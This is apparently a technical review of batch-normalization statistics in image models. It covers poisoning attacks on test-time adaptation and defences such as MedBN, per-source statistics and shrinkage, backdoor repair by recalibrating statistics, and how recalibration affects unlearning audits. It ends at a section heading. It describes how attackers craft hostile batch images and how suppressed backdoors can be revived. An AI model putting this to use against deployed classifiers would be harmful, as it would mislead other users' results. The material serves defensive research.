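*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces each channel's mean with its median, the middle value when all the values are sorted. Suppose a channel's values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker pushes 5% of them far above the rest. Half of all the values lie below the new median, and all of these are values the attacker left alone. They make up 50/95, or 52.6%, of the unaltered values, so the new median is only 0.07 standard deviations above the old one.

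Making the hostile values more extreme doesn't move the median any further, but it does move the mean. Raising those values by 20 raises the mean by 1, and raising them by 200 raises it by 10.

The median shifts by 0.14 standard deviations when the attacker supplies 10% of the values, by 0.32 at 20% and by 0.97 at 40%. Park and colleagues prove that the shift stays bounded as long as the attacker supplies less than half of the values, but an attacker who supplies more than half can set the median to any number.

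The variance is less well protected. MedBN computes it as the average squared distance from the median, and a few extreme values can still inflate it without limit. MedBN's variance is never smaller than the ordinary variance, because the average squared distance from a point is smallest when that point is the mean. In the example with 5% hostile values raised by 20, the ordinary variance is 20 and MedBN's is about 20.9. Ordinary values of +1 and −1 become 0.20 and −0.23, so they keep their signs, but the difference between them shrinks to about a fifth of normal.

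Park and colleagues also tried a more robust measure of spread, the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median. The table shows their results for models that only recompute the statistics. All the images are corrupted at the highest severity level. Hostile images make up 20% of each batch on the CIFAR benchmarks and 10% on ImageNet-C. The last two columns give error rates on other users' images.

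| Benchmark | Statistics | Targeted attack succeeds | Error, indiscriminate attack | Error, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Mean and variance | 83.9% | 31.0% | 14.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C | MedBN | 19.2% | 22.3% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Median and MAD | 2.9% | 23.5% | 18.4% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Mean and variance | 91.8% | 59.8% | 40.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | MedBN | 2.8% | 48.6% | 40.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Median and MAD | 0.1% | 53.4% | 46.1% |
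| ImageNet-C | Mean and variance | 97.8% | 81.5% | 66.6% |
| ImageNet-C | MedBN | 0.4% | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| ImageNet-C | Median and MAD | 0.3% | 85.0% | 85.1% |

MedBN lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point on the CIFAR benchmarks and by about three points on ImageNet-C. Skewed channels are a likely reason. A channel that responds only to wheels, for example, has low values almost everywhere and high values in a few places, so its median is below its mean. The network learned its weights with means, so MedBN shifts such a channel even without an attack.

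The MAD version stopped more targeted attacks but was much less accurate. Part of the lost accuracy might be avoidable. For normally distributed values, the MAD is about two-thirds of the standard deviation, and Park and colleagues' formula doesn't correct for this. Dividing by the uncorrected MAD would make the outputs about 1.5 times too large.

Wu and colleagues' repairs did worse than MedBN in the same tests. With those repairs in place, the targeted attack succeeded 33.9% of the time on CIFAR-10-C, 16.6% on CIFAR-100-C and 32.2% on ImageNet-C. Adding the median to the repairs lowered these rates to 8.8%, 2.0% and 1.1%.

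A simple running average, which started from the training statistics and gave each new batch a weight of 20%, was also surprisingly effective. On CIFAR-10-C, it held the targeted attack's success rate to 18.2%, slightly better than MedBN. The attacker in that test contaminated a single batch after a series of clean ones, which favours a running average, but the rate was only 16.1% even when every batch contained hostile images. Repetition did help the indiscriminate attack, raising the error rate on other users' images from 21.7% to 28.8%.

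MedBN protects small batches less well. When about 20% of the images were hostile, the targeted attack's success rate on CIFAR-100-C rose from 2.8% in batches of 200 to 12.7% in batches of 16.

### A later attack on MedBN

MedBN offered little protection in Nguyen and Nguyen's 2026 tests, where hostile images still made the model give the attacker's label to about 80% of images carrying the trigger.

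They attribute this to how attackers design their images. An attacker normally calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the outcome, and uses the result to alter the image. But a small change to one value usually doesn't change the median, so the calculation gives the attacker almost no guidance about how to move it. Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker instead designs the images on a copy of the model with ordinary batch normalization, where the calculation works, and then submits them to the model with MedBN. If they are right, Park and colleagues' success rates were low partly because the attacker had so little guidance, and not only because the model is hard to manipulate.

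The attacker's share of the batch may matter just as much. In Nguyen and Nguyen's main tests, the attacker supplied half of each batch. If the MedBN test used the same share, hostile values weren't a minority, so the median's guarantee didn't apply. Repeating the test with hostile shares of 5% to 20% would show which explanation matters more.

Park and colleagues tested an attacker who adapts to the defence, but the adaptation was a poor choice. It required the median of the hostile values to stay close to that of the ordinary ones, which makes the hostile images less disruptive. Against a model that combined TENT with MedBN, this attack succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the standard attack. The inflated variance is a more obvious weakness to exploit.

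Filtering out suspicious images does not reliably substitute for better estimates. Park and colleagues found that when 20% of a batch was hostile, hostile images still made up at least 15% of the images that passed two common filters. Some methods filter only the images they learn from and still compute the statistics from the whole batch. Wu and colleagues attacked one such method, ETA, with 20 hostile images in each batch of 200 and succeeded on 99.5% of ImageNet-C targets.

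### Shrinking noisy estimates

Stein shrinkage treats manipulation as a kind of noise. It builds on a 1961 result that when you estimate three or more means at once, you can reduce the total expected squared error by pulling all the estimates towards a common value, even if the quantities are unrelated. A normalization layer estimates a mean for every channel, so the result seems to apply.

Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025), in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization*, multiply every channel's mean by the same factor, which pulls them all towards zero:

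1 − (C − 2)s²/‖μ‖²

Here C is the number of channels, s² is the estimated variance of the noise in the means, and ‖μ‖² is the sum of the squared means. With 64 channels and ‖μ‖² = 64, the correction shrinks the means by 1% when s = 0.1 and by 24% when s = 0.5. A different correction for the variances adds the same small amount to each one, based on the geometric mean of all the channels' variances.

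The paper proves that shrinkage still reduces the total expected error when someone adds perturbations to the data. But the proof assumes that the perturbations are independent of the data, average zero, and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Someone who poisons a batch breaks the first two assumptions, because they study the model, and sometimes the other images in the batch, and then choose hostile images that push the statistics in a particular direction.

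The formula also gives less protection as the attack gets stronger. If an attack raises ‖μ‖² from 64 to 640 and the noise estimate stays at s = 0.5, the shrinkage falls from 24% to about 2%. And a smaller total error doesn't guarantee a smaller error in the channels that the attacker cares about.

Ivolgina and colleagues tested random noise and two standard attacks, FGSM and PGD, which alter the image that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. They didn't test hostile images that change other users' results. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 32, shrinkage raised a ResNet-9's accuracy from 29.8% to 60.7% under 3% noise and from 0.3% to 42.7% under the weakest FGSM attack. On clean images, shrinkage raised accuracy from 79.2% to 80.9% with batches of 32 but lowered it from 81.7% to 80.8% with batches of 64.

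These large gains don't confirm the theorem, because the formula given for the random noise describes a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails than the proof allows. FGSM is a weak test because it takes only a single step, but the paper also reports gains against PGD, which takes many. In a separate test on brain scans with 3% noise, accuracy was almost the same with shrinkage (71.8%) as without it (71.2%).

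### Separate statistics for each source

A more direct solution is to stop mixing inputs from different sources. *Agent-Wise Test-Time Normalization for Camera-Based Cooperative Perception with Corrupted Collaborators* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to cars that share information from their cameras. Each car converts its images into a feature map and sends it to a receiving car, which combines the maps to detect objects. If fog covers only one car's cameras, batch statistics over all the cars fit neither the foggy images nor the clear ones.

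Pooling batch statistics harmed even the car with clear cameras. Wang and colleagues measured how well the receiving car could detect objects from its own features alone. They used average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts a detection as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlap enough. The car scored 38.3 with the stored statistics, but only 31.6 to 34.7 when it shared batch statistics with a partner whose images were foggy, blurred, too bright or partly covered.

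The AgentNorm method normalizes each partner's features with that partner's own statistics, and the receiving car's features with the stored statistics. The table shows combined detection scores for two of the four models tested.

| Model | Partners' cameras | Stored statistics | Pooled statistics | AgentNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFuse | Heavy fog | 37.3 | 40.7 | 52.0 |
| AttFuse | Clear | 56.8 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
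| V2X-ViT | Heavy fog | 29.7 | 45.9 | 58.9 |
| V2X-ViT | Clear | 66.5 | 71.1 | 68.5 |

With clear cameras, AgentNorm's separate statistics did slightly worse than pooled ones. AgentNorm also failed when a black rectangle covered half of each image, scoring lower than the stored statistics in three of the four models, because normalization can't restore missing content.

AgentNorm computes its statistics from only four camera images per car. Four are probably enough because a street scene contains many kinds of objects, so its statistics are less one-sided than those of a photo of one cat. A photo-labelling service that computed separate statistics for each customer could not rely on each customer's photos being so varied.

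The experiments also support Wu and colleagues' decision to treat later layers differently. Under fog with AttFuse, using the partners' own statistics only in the part of the network that processes the camera images gave 51.9, almost the full benefit. Using them only in the later part gave 31.4, which is worse than no adaptation. At least in this network, keeping the training statistics in the later layers would lose very little of the benefit.

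Wang and colleagues studied bad weather and faulty cameras, but did not test deliberate attacks. With AgentNorm, a hostile partner could no longer affect the receiving car's own features through shared statistics, but it could still send misleading features for the car to combine with its own. In the simulated tests, all the partners in a scene shared one set of statistics, so a hostile partner could have affected the others. A secure version would also need separate statistics for each partner.

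### What complete isolation costs

Batch isolation means an input's result doesn't depend on the other inputs processed with it. Fixed statistics provide this if the weights are fixed too, but they can't adjust to fog or blur. Group normalization also provides batch isolation, because it uses only one image at a time, averaging over the positions and a group of channels. But the operator has to train a network with group normalization from the start and can't simply swap it into an existing checkpoint.

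A model can also adapt to each input separately and then discard the changes. In Schneider and colleagues' tests on corrupted photos, blending the stored statistics with those of a single image gave a little over a third as much improvement as using new statistics from many images. The blend did slightly better than group normalization. Other single-input methods also take gradient steps. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) describes one, MEMO, which makes several altered copies of an image and adjusts the model so that its average prediction over them is more decisive. This requires extra computation for every image. Wu and colleagues say that single-input methods usually perform worse than those that use a whole batch.

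Processing one image at a time doesn't isolate users from each other if changes to the model carry over to the next image. OriTTA, for example, takes single images but keeps its updated affine parameters, so a hostile image could still affect later users. To prevent this, the operator would have to restore the original model after every input, which would discard whatever the model had learned from earlier ones.

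Robust estimates fall between these options. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10-C images, MedBN's error without an attack was 15.2%, compared with 43.5% for the unadapted network in Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiment. The two networks differ, but MedBN clearly keeps most of the benefit of adapting. However, hostile images still sometimes succeed, and they succeed more often as their share of the batch grows. With 40% hostile images, Park and colleagues' targeted attack succeeded 38% of the time against MedBN on CIFAR-10-C.

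A median also reduces the influence of any small minority, whether hostile or honest. If ten users in a batch of 200 upload foggy photos and everyone else's are clear, the fog will have little effect on the median. The ten users who need adaptation then get almost the same statistics as they would without it.

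## Can new statistics remove a backdoor?

In published tests, new statistics stopped most backdoors from working. But the defender usually had to find or know the trigger first, and changing only the statistics leaves in place the weights that respond to the trigger. Nobody seems to have published a test of the simplest repair, recalibration on clean images, across several kinds of backdoor.

### Why a trigger can be cancelled

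*UNIT* (2024) compared the activations of backdoor neurons on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. In a clean model the two sets of activations looked the same, but in a backdoored model the triggered images produced much higher values. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, add that a trigger tends to activate similar neurons regardless of the image. If the resulting shift is the same for every image, a stored mean can cancel it.

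Suppose ordinary images have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in some channel, and the trigger adds 10. If 10% of the training images carried the trigger, the running mean after training is 1 and the running variance is 10. The table shows the layer's average output under different statistics, with γ = 1 and β = 0.

| Running statistics | Mean | Variance | Ordinary images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
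| From the poisoned training data | 1 | 10 | −0.32 | 2.85 |
| Same, with the mean raised by 10 | 11 | 10 | −3.48 | −0.32 |
| Recomputed from triggered images | 10 | 1 | −10 | 0 |
| Recomputed from clean images | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Raising the mean by 10 gives triggered images the output that ordinary images used to have, so this channel no longer passes the trigger on. But it also lowers the output for ordinary images far below its usual level. No single mean gives both kinds of image the usual output, so a repair must either cause some damage or use the new statistics only for suspicious images.

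More generally, if the trigger moves a channel's mean from a to b and multiplies its standard deviation by r, the statistics that cancel it are

μ′ = b − r(a − μ) and σ′² = r²σ²

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, derive an equivalent formula for the mean. (Their variance formula has r where it should have r², apparently a slip.) They also prove that, in a simple two-class network, the share of triggered images that get their true label increases steadily as the statistics move from the old values to the corrected ones.

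### Changing only the statistics

Li and colleagues' method keeps every trained weight and affine parameter fixed. The defender needs a small set of clean, labelled images and a reconstruction of the trigger. To reconstruct the trigger, a detector searches for a small change to the input that makes the model give many different images the same label. If one label needs an unusually small change, the detector flags that label as the attacker's target.

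The defender then adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images and adjusts the means and standard deviations until the activations match those of the same images without the trigger. Gradient descent chooses the statistics, so this isn't ordinary recalibration. It adjusts fewer than 10,000 numbers in a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million trainable parameters.

The defender keeps both versions of the model. The original classifies every image, and the defender uses its answer unless it is the flagged label. In that case, the corrected copy classifies the image again, and the defender uses the copy's answer. This avoids most of the loss of accuracy on ordinary images, but the backdoored model remains in use.

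Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) test a simpler repair called BN-cleaning in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*. The defender passes images with the trigger through the model and lets the running statistics update as usual. BN-cleaning needs no labels or gradient steps, and one or two images per class were enough.

Here too, the defender must first find the trigger. Zhou and colleagues look for it in the images that users submit. Their program searches each image for a small region that determines the model's answer, then pastes that region onto ten clean images. If the model gives most of them the same label as the submitted image, the region is probably a trigger. The defender therefore cannot repair the model until the program catches an attacker using the backdoor.

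### Retraining the affine parameters

Zhou and colleagues' other repair, BN-unlearning, trains the batch-normalization layers on triggered images with their correct labels while all other layers stay frozen. This changes γ and β by gradient descent and also changes the running statistics, so we can't tell from its results what either change would do alone.

The table compares these repairs. Li and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and Zhou and colleagues used a ResNet-20 on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photos in 43 classes. Each cell gives the value before and after repair.

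| Repair | Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, statistics only | Small patch | 91.22% → 90.32% | 95.73% → 1.39% |
| Li, statistics only | Slight warping | 90.32% → 89.45% | 91.53% → 0.41% |
| Li, statistics only | Blended picture | 92.64% → 89.42% | 97.31% → 12.83% |
| Li, statistics only | Faint stripes | 92.66% → 87.16% | 99.91% → 1.58% |
| BN-cleaning, statistics only | Slight warping | 99.67% → 99.79% | 99.67% → 2.5% |
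| BN-cleaning, statistics only | Blended picture | 99.33% → 93.01% | 99.87% → 1.1% |
| BN-cleaning, statistics only | Faint stripes | 99.94% → 99.97% | 99.83% → 0% |
| BN-unlearning | Slight warping | 99.67% → 99.87% | 99.67% → 0% |
| BN-unlearning | Blended picture | 99.33% → 99.77% | 99.87% → 0% |
| BN-unlearning | Faint stripes | 99.94% → 99.97% | 99.83% → 0% |

With only ten clean images per class, Li and colleagues' method still cut the patch attack's success rate to 1.85%. It also worked against an attack designed to keep the activation shift small, lowering that attack's success rate from 99.78% to 0.72%.

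A model with a low attack success rate can still mislabel images that contain the trigger. After Li and colleagues' repair, the model gave the correct label to 88% of images with the patch, but only 63% of those with the blended picture and 34% of those with stripes. Most of the rest got a wrong label other than the attacker's target. Zhou and colleagues didn't report this measure.

The results in the table from Zhou and colleagues also give the defender an advantage, because they assume the trigger is already known. The program that searches for triggers looks for a rectangular patch, but these triggers cover the whole image, so Zhou and colleagues generated the triggered images with the attack itself. The fairer test uses patches that the program found. In that test, with one image per class, BN-cleaning lowered attack success from over 99% to 0.26% on traffic signs and 0.02% on faces.

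The repairs show that the trigger's signal passes through the batch-normalization layers and that changing these layers can block it. Zhou and colleagues go too far in concluding that the backdoor is hidden there, because one of the networks they attacked, a VGG-16, has no such layers, and the attack on it succeeded every time. The filters that detect the trigger may be elsewhere.

### Replacing the normalization step

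The third approach changes the model while it is in use. Kadir and colleagues replace each batch-normalization layer with a step that normalizes with batch statistics and has no γ or β. The defender doesn't need to find the trigger, collect clean images or train anything.

They tested it on three kinds of fine-tuning attack. Simple Fooling changes the heat map that explains the model's answer, but not the answer itself. Red Herring changes both, so that the false heat map draws attention away from the trigger. Full Disguise changes the answer but keeps the heat map looking as it would without an attack.

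On CIFAR-10, the replacement cut Red Herring's success rate from 100% to between 1% and 10%, and Full Disguise's from 100% to between 0% and 6%. The heat maps became much closer to the originals in most tests. On traffic signs, both attacks fell to 0%, except that Full Disguise still succeeded 57% of the time when it had been trained to preserve heat maps based on simple gradients. In the Simple Fooling tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary images was 91% before and after the replacement, which is surprising because the later weights were trained with γ and β in place.

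These results cover only an attacker who fine-tunes the whole model, including its batch-normalization layers. Kadir and colleagues also tried leaving those layers out of the attack or replacing them beforehand. In both cases, accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 91% to about 12%, so they dismissed these attacks as easy to notice. They left defending networks without batch normalization to future work.

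The experiment both drops the affine parameters and switches to batch statistics. The switch could explain much of the success if the test batches contained only triggered images. The batch mean would then include the trigger's full shift, and subtracting it would cancel the trigger, as in the third row of the first table. With one triggered image among 99 ordinary ones, the mean would include only a hundredth of the shift. Kadir and colleagues report that the defence kept attack success very low even with a batch size of 1, but a batch of one triggered image also contains no ordinary images. A test with mixed batches would settle whether the defence depends on this. Batch statistics also let one user's images affect another's results again.

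### How this compares with newer removal methods

Two large comparisons from 2025 include no method that changes only the statistics, so the older results can only be compared with them indirectly. Iwahana and colleagues tested nine removal methods against six attacks, giving the defender 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, their own method, which fine-tunes the weights, lowered average attack success from 99.7% to 2.4% and clean accuracy from 93.7% to 92.2%. Another fine-tuning method, FT-SAM, did slightly better, with 2.0% attack success and 92.9% clean accuracy. Li and colleagues' results are about as good for most triggers, and they used fewer clean images. But the attacks and training recipes differ, so this doesn't show which method is better.

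The same method can also perform very differently on another dataset. On traffic signs, FT-SAM left average attack success at 34% and had no effect on the patch trigger. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found similar variation across over 3,000 experiments with 16 defences. Zhou and colleagues' near-perfect results on one small network are therefore weak evidence of how well their method would work on larger ones.

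*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight defences and counted a defence as successful if it brought attack success below 15%. The blended trigger was the hardest to remove. When 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images carried it, only Peng and colleagues' method succeeded, lowering the rate from 94.9% to 12.5%. The blended trigger was also the hardest for the statistics-only repairs. It kept the highest success rate in the table under Li and colleagues' repair, and BN-cleaning lost six points of accuracy in suppressing it.

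In one of Peng and colleagues' results, Neural Cleanse left both accuracy and attack success on this model exactly as they were, probably because it found nothing to repair. Neural Cleanse has to find the trigger first, and it reconstructs triggers in much the same way as Li and colleagues' detector. That detector caught every backdoor in Li and colleagues' own tests, but if it missed one, their method would leave the model unchanged too.

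Backdoors from newer attacks may be even harder to remove. *IU* (2026) presents a nearly invisible trigger for ImageNet classifiers. Fine-tuning and fine-pruning, which removes suspicious neurons before fine-tuning, lowered the attack's success rate by only 3.6 to 7.8 percentage points, leaving it between 65% and 88%.

Average accuracy can also hide the harm a repair does to one class. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluations should report how well a repair preserves ordinary performance separately from overall accuracy. With the patch trigger, for example, the corrected copy from Li and colleagues' method wrongly flagged 14% of the ordinary images in the target class, but overall accuracy fell by less than a point because that class is only a tenth of the data. If the target class were "stop sign", those errors could be dangerous even though the average barely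 changed.

### Would recalibration on clean images work?

A defender who hasn't found the trigger can still recalibrate on clean images. Zhou and colleagues leave the use of data without triggers to future work.

The one-channel example suggests that recalibrating on clean images could strengthen the trigger's signal. Clean images give a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which raises the output for a triggered image from 2.85 to 10, because the statistics from the poisoned training data had partly normalized the trigger. In a real network, the later layers would also be recalibrated, which could offset some of the increase. Most of these attacks already succeed nearly every time, so a test might show no change even if the signal became stronger.

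Fine-tuning on clean images in training mode also updates the normalization statistics, so it provides some indirect evidence. In Iwahana and colleagues' comparison, fine-pruning left the patch trigger's success rate at 100% on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. If those runs used training mode, clean statistics were not enough to stop that backdoor, even combined with fine-tuning. A direct test would take little compute, because it needs only existing backdoored checkpoints and one pass through a few thousand clean images for each.

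### Suppression or removal

The main objection to all these repairs is that a low attack success rate may mean only that the backdoor is inactive. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) makes this argument about repair methods in general. It proposes measuring "post-purification robustness", or how well a repaired model resists attempts to bring the backdoor back. One of its tests retunes the repaired model, and another reactivates the backdoor using only queries to the model.

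A repair that changes only the statistics leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who restores the old statistics gets the old model back, including its backdoor. An honest user might also reactivate the backdoor by recalibrating on clean images. In the one-channel example, recalibrating would replace the mean of 11 that cancels the trigger with a mean of 0.

BN-unlearning is harder to undo by accident, because recalibration doesn't restore the old γ and β. But BN-unlearning leaves the filters unchanged, so some set of statistics would probably bring back the original behaviour, unless the repair reversed the sign of a γ or set one to zero.

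To tell whether a repair removed the backdoor or only suppressed it, an experimenter could freeze the repaired weights, change only the running statistics, and measure attack success with the original trigger after each change.

| Running statistics | What it means if the backdoor returns |
|---|---|
| Copied from the model before repair | The remaining weights can still carry out the attack |
| Recomputed from clean images | Routine recalibration can undo the repair |
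| Recomputed from blurred or foggy images | Adapting to new conditions can undo it |
| Optimized to make the trigger work | Someone who can edit the checkpoint can undo it |

The experiment needs a control model of the same design that never had the backdoor but went through the same repair. Without it, the last test could be misleading, because optimizing the statistics might create a new backdoor instead of reviving the old one. If a backdoor is much easier to produce in the repaired model than in the control, the repair only suppressed the original. If it is equally hard in both, the experimenter should also fine-tune both models on a few triggered images, since weights can hold traces of a backdoor that changing the statistics can't reveal.

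## Can new statistics undo machine unlearning, or only change its measurement?

New statistics have undone unlearning in some cases and changed only its measurement in others. In *The BatchNorm Illusion*, Kalani, Mandal and colleagues (2026) recomputed the running statistics of models they had put through unlearning. This reversed the measured forgetting by up to 78 percentage points without changing any weights. In *Published Unlearning Numbers Move per Checkpoint*, Shen and Li (2026) did the same to checkpoints that other researchers had released. Most of the published accuracies barely changed, and few models switched between passing and failing.

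### How researchers judge unlearning

The ideal result of unlearning is a model retrained from scratch without the removed data. An unlearning method is meant to produce a similar model with much less computation. Evaluators compare the two models' accuracy on the removed data, the retained data and test images not used to train either model.

A good method doesn't always bring accuracy on the removed data down to zero. In an example from *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026), a ResNet-18 had to forget a random 1% of its training images from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photos in 200 classes. NegGrad, one of the methods tested, takes gradient steps that increase the model's error on the removed data. The last column shows how well an attacker can tell whether an image was in the training data; 50% is chance.

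| Model | Retained data | Removed data | Test data | Membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.98% | 99.96% | 59.64% | 81.56% |
| Retrained without the removed data | 99.98% | 58.52% | 59.54% | 49.28% |
| Unlearned with NegGrad | 99.98% | 99.72% | 58.85% | 81.44% |

The retrained model scores 58.5% on the removed images because it was never trained on them. NegGrad has forgotten almost nothing here. If a method removes a whole class instead, the target score is zero, since a model never trained on cats labelled "cat" has not learned to give that answer.

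In MU-Bench, a public collection of unlearned models, a checkpoint passes if its accuracy on the removed data is within 5 points of its test accuracy. The NegGrad model above would fail, with a gap of 41 points.

Shen and Li point out a mismatch in this comparison. A retrained model's running statistics come only from retained data, while an unlearned checkpoint's statistics depend on the unlearning method. Some methods keep the original model's statistics, which include the removed data, and others continue updating them while the weights change. Shen and Li found 19 unlearning papers that compared batch-normalized networks with a retrained model, and only four of them mentioned the running statistics. Some of the others may have handled the statistics carefully without saying so. One of the four is *PURGE*, whose early runs collapsed because of single-class batches.

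### Reversals of up to 78 points

Kalani and colleagues trained their own models, applied nine unlearning methods, then recalibrated the models and measured accuracy on the removed data again. According to Shen and Li, they attribute the apparent forgetting to the running statistics, not the weights. The 78-point reversal is the largest, so it doesn't show what a typical method would do.

Saffarini's experiment suggests how normalization statistics could make a network appear to have forgotten a class that its weights can still identify. Single-class batches in training mode pull the running statistics towards the class to be forgotten, and same-class statistics cut accuracy to 3.5% in Saffarini's network.

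For example, a channel might have a mean of 1 for the class to be forgotten and an average of −0.11 for the other nine classes, so that the overall mean is 0. After 22 batches containing only that class, at PyTorch's default setting, the stored mean is 0.9. Images from the class now give an average output of 0.1 instead of 1, and the model seems to have forgotten them. Recomputing the mean from retained data gives −0.11 and raises their average output to 1.11.

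That last number is slightly higher than the original 1 because recalibrating on retained data, which contain no images of the removed class, gives that class a small boost. The same effect appeared in the CIFAR-10 network that assigned new images to whichever class was missing from the batch.

What a reversal proves depends on whether a whole class or a random sample of images was removed. Recalibration uses no labels, and if it also uses no images of the removed class, it can't teach the model that class. A large recovery would then mean that the weights could recognize the class all along. If a random sample was removed, a model that had forgotten those images should still classify them about as accurately as test images. A rise from near zero to that level shows only that the model had been damaged and works again. Accuracy well above the retrained model's would be a sign that the model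 still retains information about the removed images.

### What recalibration does to published checkpoints

Shen and Li tested whether the problem affects published results. Using two public releases that report accuracies for each checkpoint, they reproduced the published accuracies of 263 checkpoints to within 2 points. They recalibrated 221 of these, all from MU-Bench, ten times each with a new sample of retained images. They counted a checkpoint as moved only if its accuracy on the removed data rose by more than 1.2 points all ten times.

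By that standard, 47 checkpoints moved, with a median change of 2.2 points. The threshold is about the typical spread between published runs that differ only in random seed. The count depends somewhat on the threshold, since 56 checkpoints moved by more than 1.0 point and 31 by more than 1.5.

The table shows the result for each method. "Bad teaching" trains the model to imitate an incompetent teacher on the removed data, and "random label" trains it on the same data with random labels. The counts come from the first eight recalibrations, when 48 checkpoints still met the standard.

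| Dataset | Method | Checkpoints | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Bad teaching | 18 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | NegGrad | 45 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random label | 8 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bad teaching | 40 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | NegGrad | 55 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random label | 55 | 6 |

On CIFAR-100, NegGrad's average change was only 0.83 points, small enough for Shen and Li to treat the method as unaffected. But eight of its 45 checkpoints changed by more than the threshold, so the average can mislead someone judging a single checkpoint.

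Recalibration changed twelve pass or fail verdicts, some in each direction. A tiny shift can change the verdict on a checkpoint that was already close to the limit, so Shen and Li also measured how much recalibration moves a model from which nothing has been removed. Based on this, they allowed 0.736 points for ordinary recalibration effects. Only four of the changed verdicts involved a larger shift, and only two did so in all ten recalibrations. The ranking of methods was also fairly stable. In 32 pairwise comparisons, recalibration never reversed the order of the methods on removed data and reversed it three times on test data.

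Shen and Li then trained 45 more CIFAR-100 models to be close to the pass mark, so that a verdict could easily change. Recalibration moved 20 of them by more than 1.87 points, the threshold for this group, and one by 13.3, but no verdict changed. In 33 of the 45, recalibration raised accuracy more on the removed data than on test data, which widened the gap between them, and 30 models were already failing because that gap was too wide. The closest model came within 0.2 points of a different verdict.

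Shen and Li excluded every checkpoint made with SalUn, a popular method, from all these counts, mostly because they couldn't reproduce its published accuracy on removed data. On CIFAR-10 in MU-Bench, 54 of the 55 SalUn checkpoints matched the published accuracy on retained and test data but not on removed data. The release apparently doesn't document which images were counted as removed. The audit therefore doesn't show how recalibration affects SalUn's results.

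### Stale statistics or surviving data?

Some checkpoints behave differently with new statistics. The saved statistics might contain traces of the removed data, or they might be stale, meaning they describe signals the network produced before its weights changed. Shen and Li attribute the difference to staleness.

They tested the other explanation on 20 checkpoints by recomputing the statistics from pools of equal size, with and without removed images. Accuracy on the removed data changed by 0.015 points when the pool contained removed images in their usual proportion, and by 0.057 points when it contained all of them. The change was less than half a point for every checkpoint.

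This test had little chance of finding an effect. If removed images make up a share s of the pool, a channel's mean differs from the retained mean by

s(μ_removed − μ_retained)

MU-Bench's removed data are apparently random samples, since a model must treat them like test images to pass. Two random samples from the same source have nearly the same channel means, so the difference in brackets is close to zero almost regardless of how much information about the removed data the model retains. The difference could be much larger if the removed data were a whole class. If the class mean is one standard deviation from that of the other classes and the class makes up a tenth of the pool, including it shifts the pool's mean by 0.1 standard deviations.

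The other release in the audit, Unlearning Comparator, provides better evidence because it removes whole classes from a CIFAR-10 classifier. It also includes retrained models. The table shows how much recalibration changed accuracy, averaged over ten checkpoints, on the classes each model was supposed to keep.

| Method | Average change |
|---|---|
| Retraining without the class | +0.01 points |
| CF-k | +0.05 points |
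| AdvNegGrad | +1.92 points |
| SSD | +11.38 points |

CF-k's checkpoints keep the original model's statistics, which include data from the removed class, yet recalibration made almost no difference. If traces of the class in the statistics mattered much, recalibration should have changed CF-k's results. The staleness explanation fits well here because CF-k retrains only the last few layers. The earlier layers produce the same signals as before, so their old statistics are still accurate.

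SSD shrinks the weights that matter most for the removed data. Like pruning, this may leave normalization layers dividing by variances that are now too large. However, three badly damaged checkpoints account for most of SSD's average, and all three had failed the release's pass rule. AdvNegGrad, a variant of NegGrad, gives more reliable evidence of an effect, because its accuracy rose relative to the retrained models for all ten removed classes.

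Normalization statistics can go stale whether or not a method updates them. Suppose each gradient step moves a channel's true mean by 0.01 standard deviations in the same direction. A running mean that replaces a share m of its value at each step settles (1 − m)/m steps behind. At PyTorch's default of m = 0.1, that is nine steps, or an error of 0.09 standard deviations. Frozen statistics fall one step further behind each time, so after 70 steps their error is 0.7 standard deviations. Freezing the statistics, as *PURGE* does, keeps single-class batches from contaminating them but lets them go stale.

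In another experiment, Shen and Li trained pairs of models with identical weights. One model in each pair updated its statistics during unlearning and the other didn't. Test accuracy within a pair differed by 9.5 to 75.8 points, and the statistics must have caused this gap because nothing else differed.

Such a gap might grow with the distance the weights have moved, so Shen and Li compared two kinds of procedure at equal distances. The gap was 33.8 points larger (interval 21 to 46) for the kind whose batches included removed data. They attribute the difference to the path the weights took while the statistics accumulated, because both kinds processed mostly the same images. The difference could also arise because removed images contributed to the statistics in only one kind. One could separate the two causes by saving the weights at every step, replaying them in order and updating the statistics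 on retained images alone.

### Why the two studies differ

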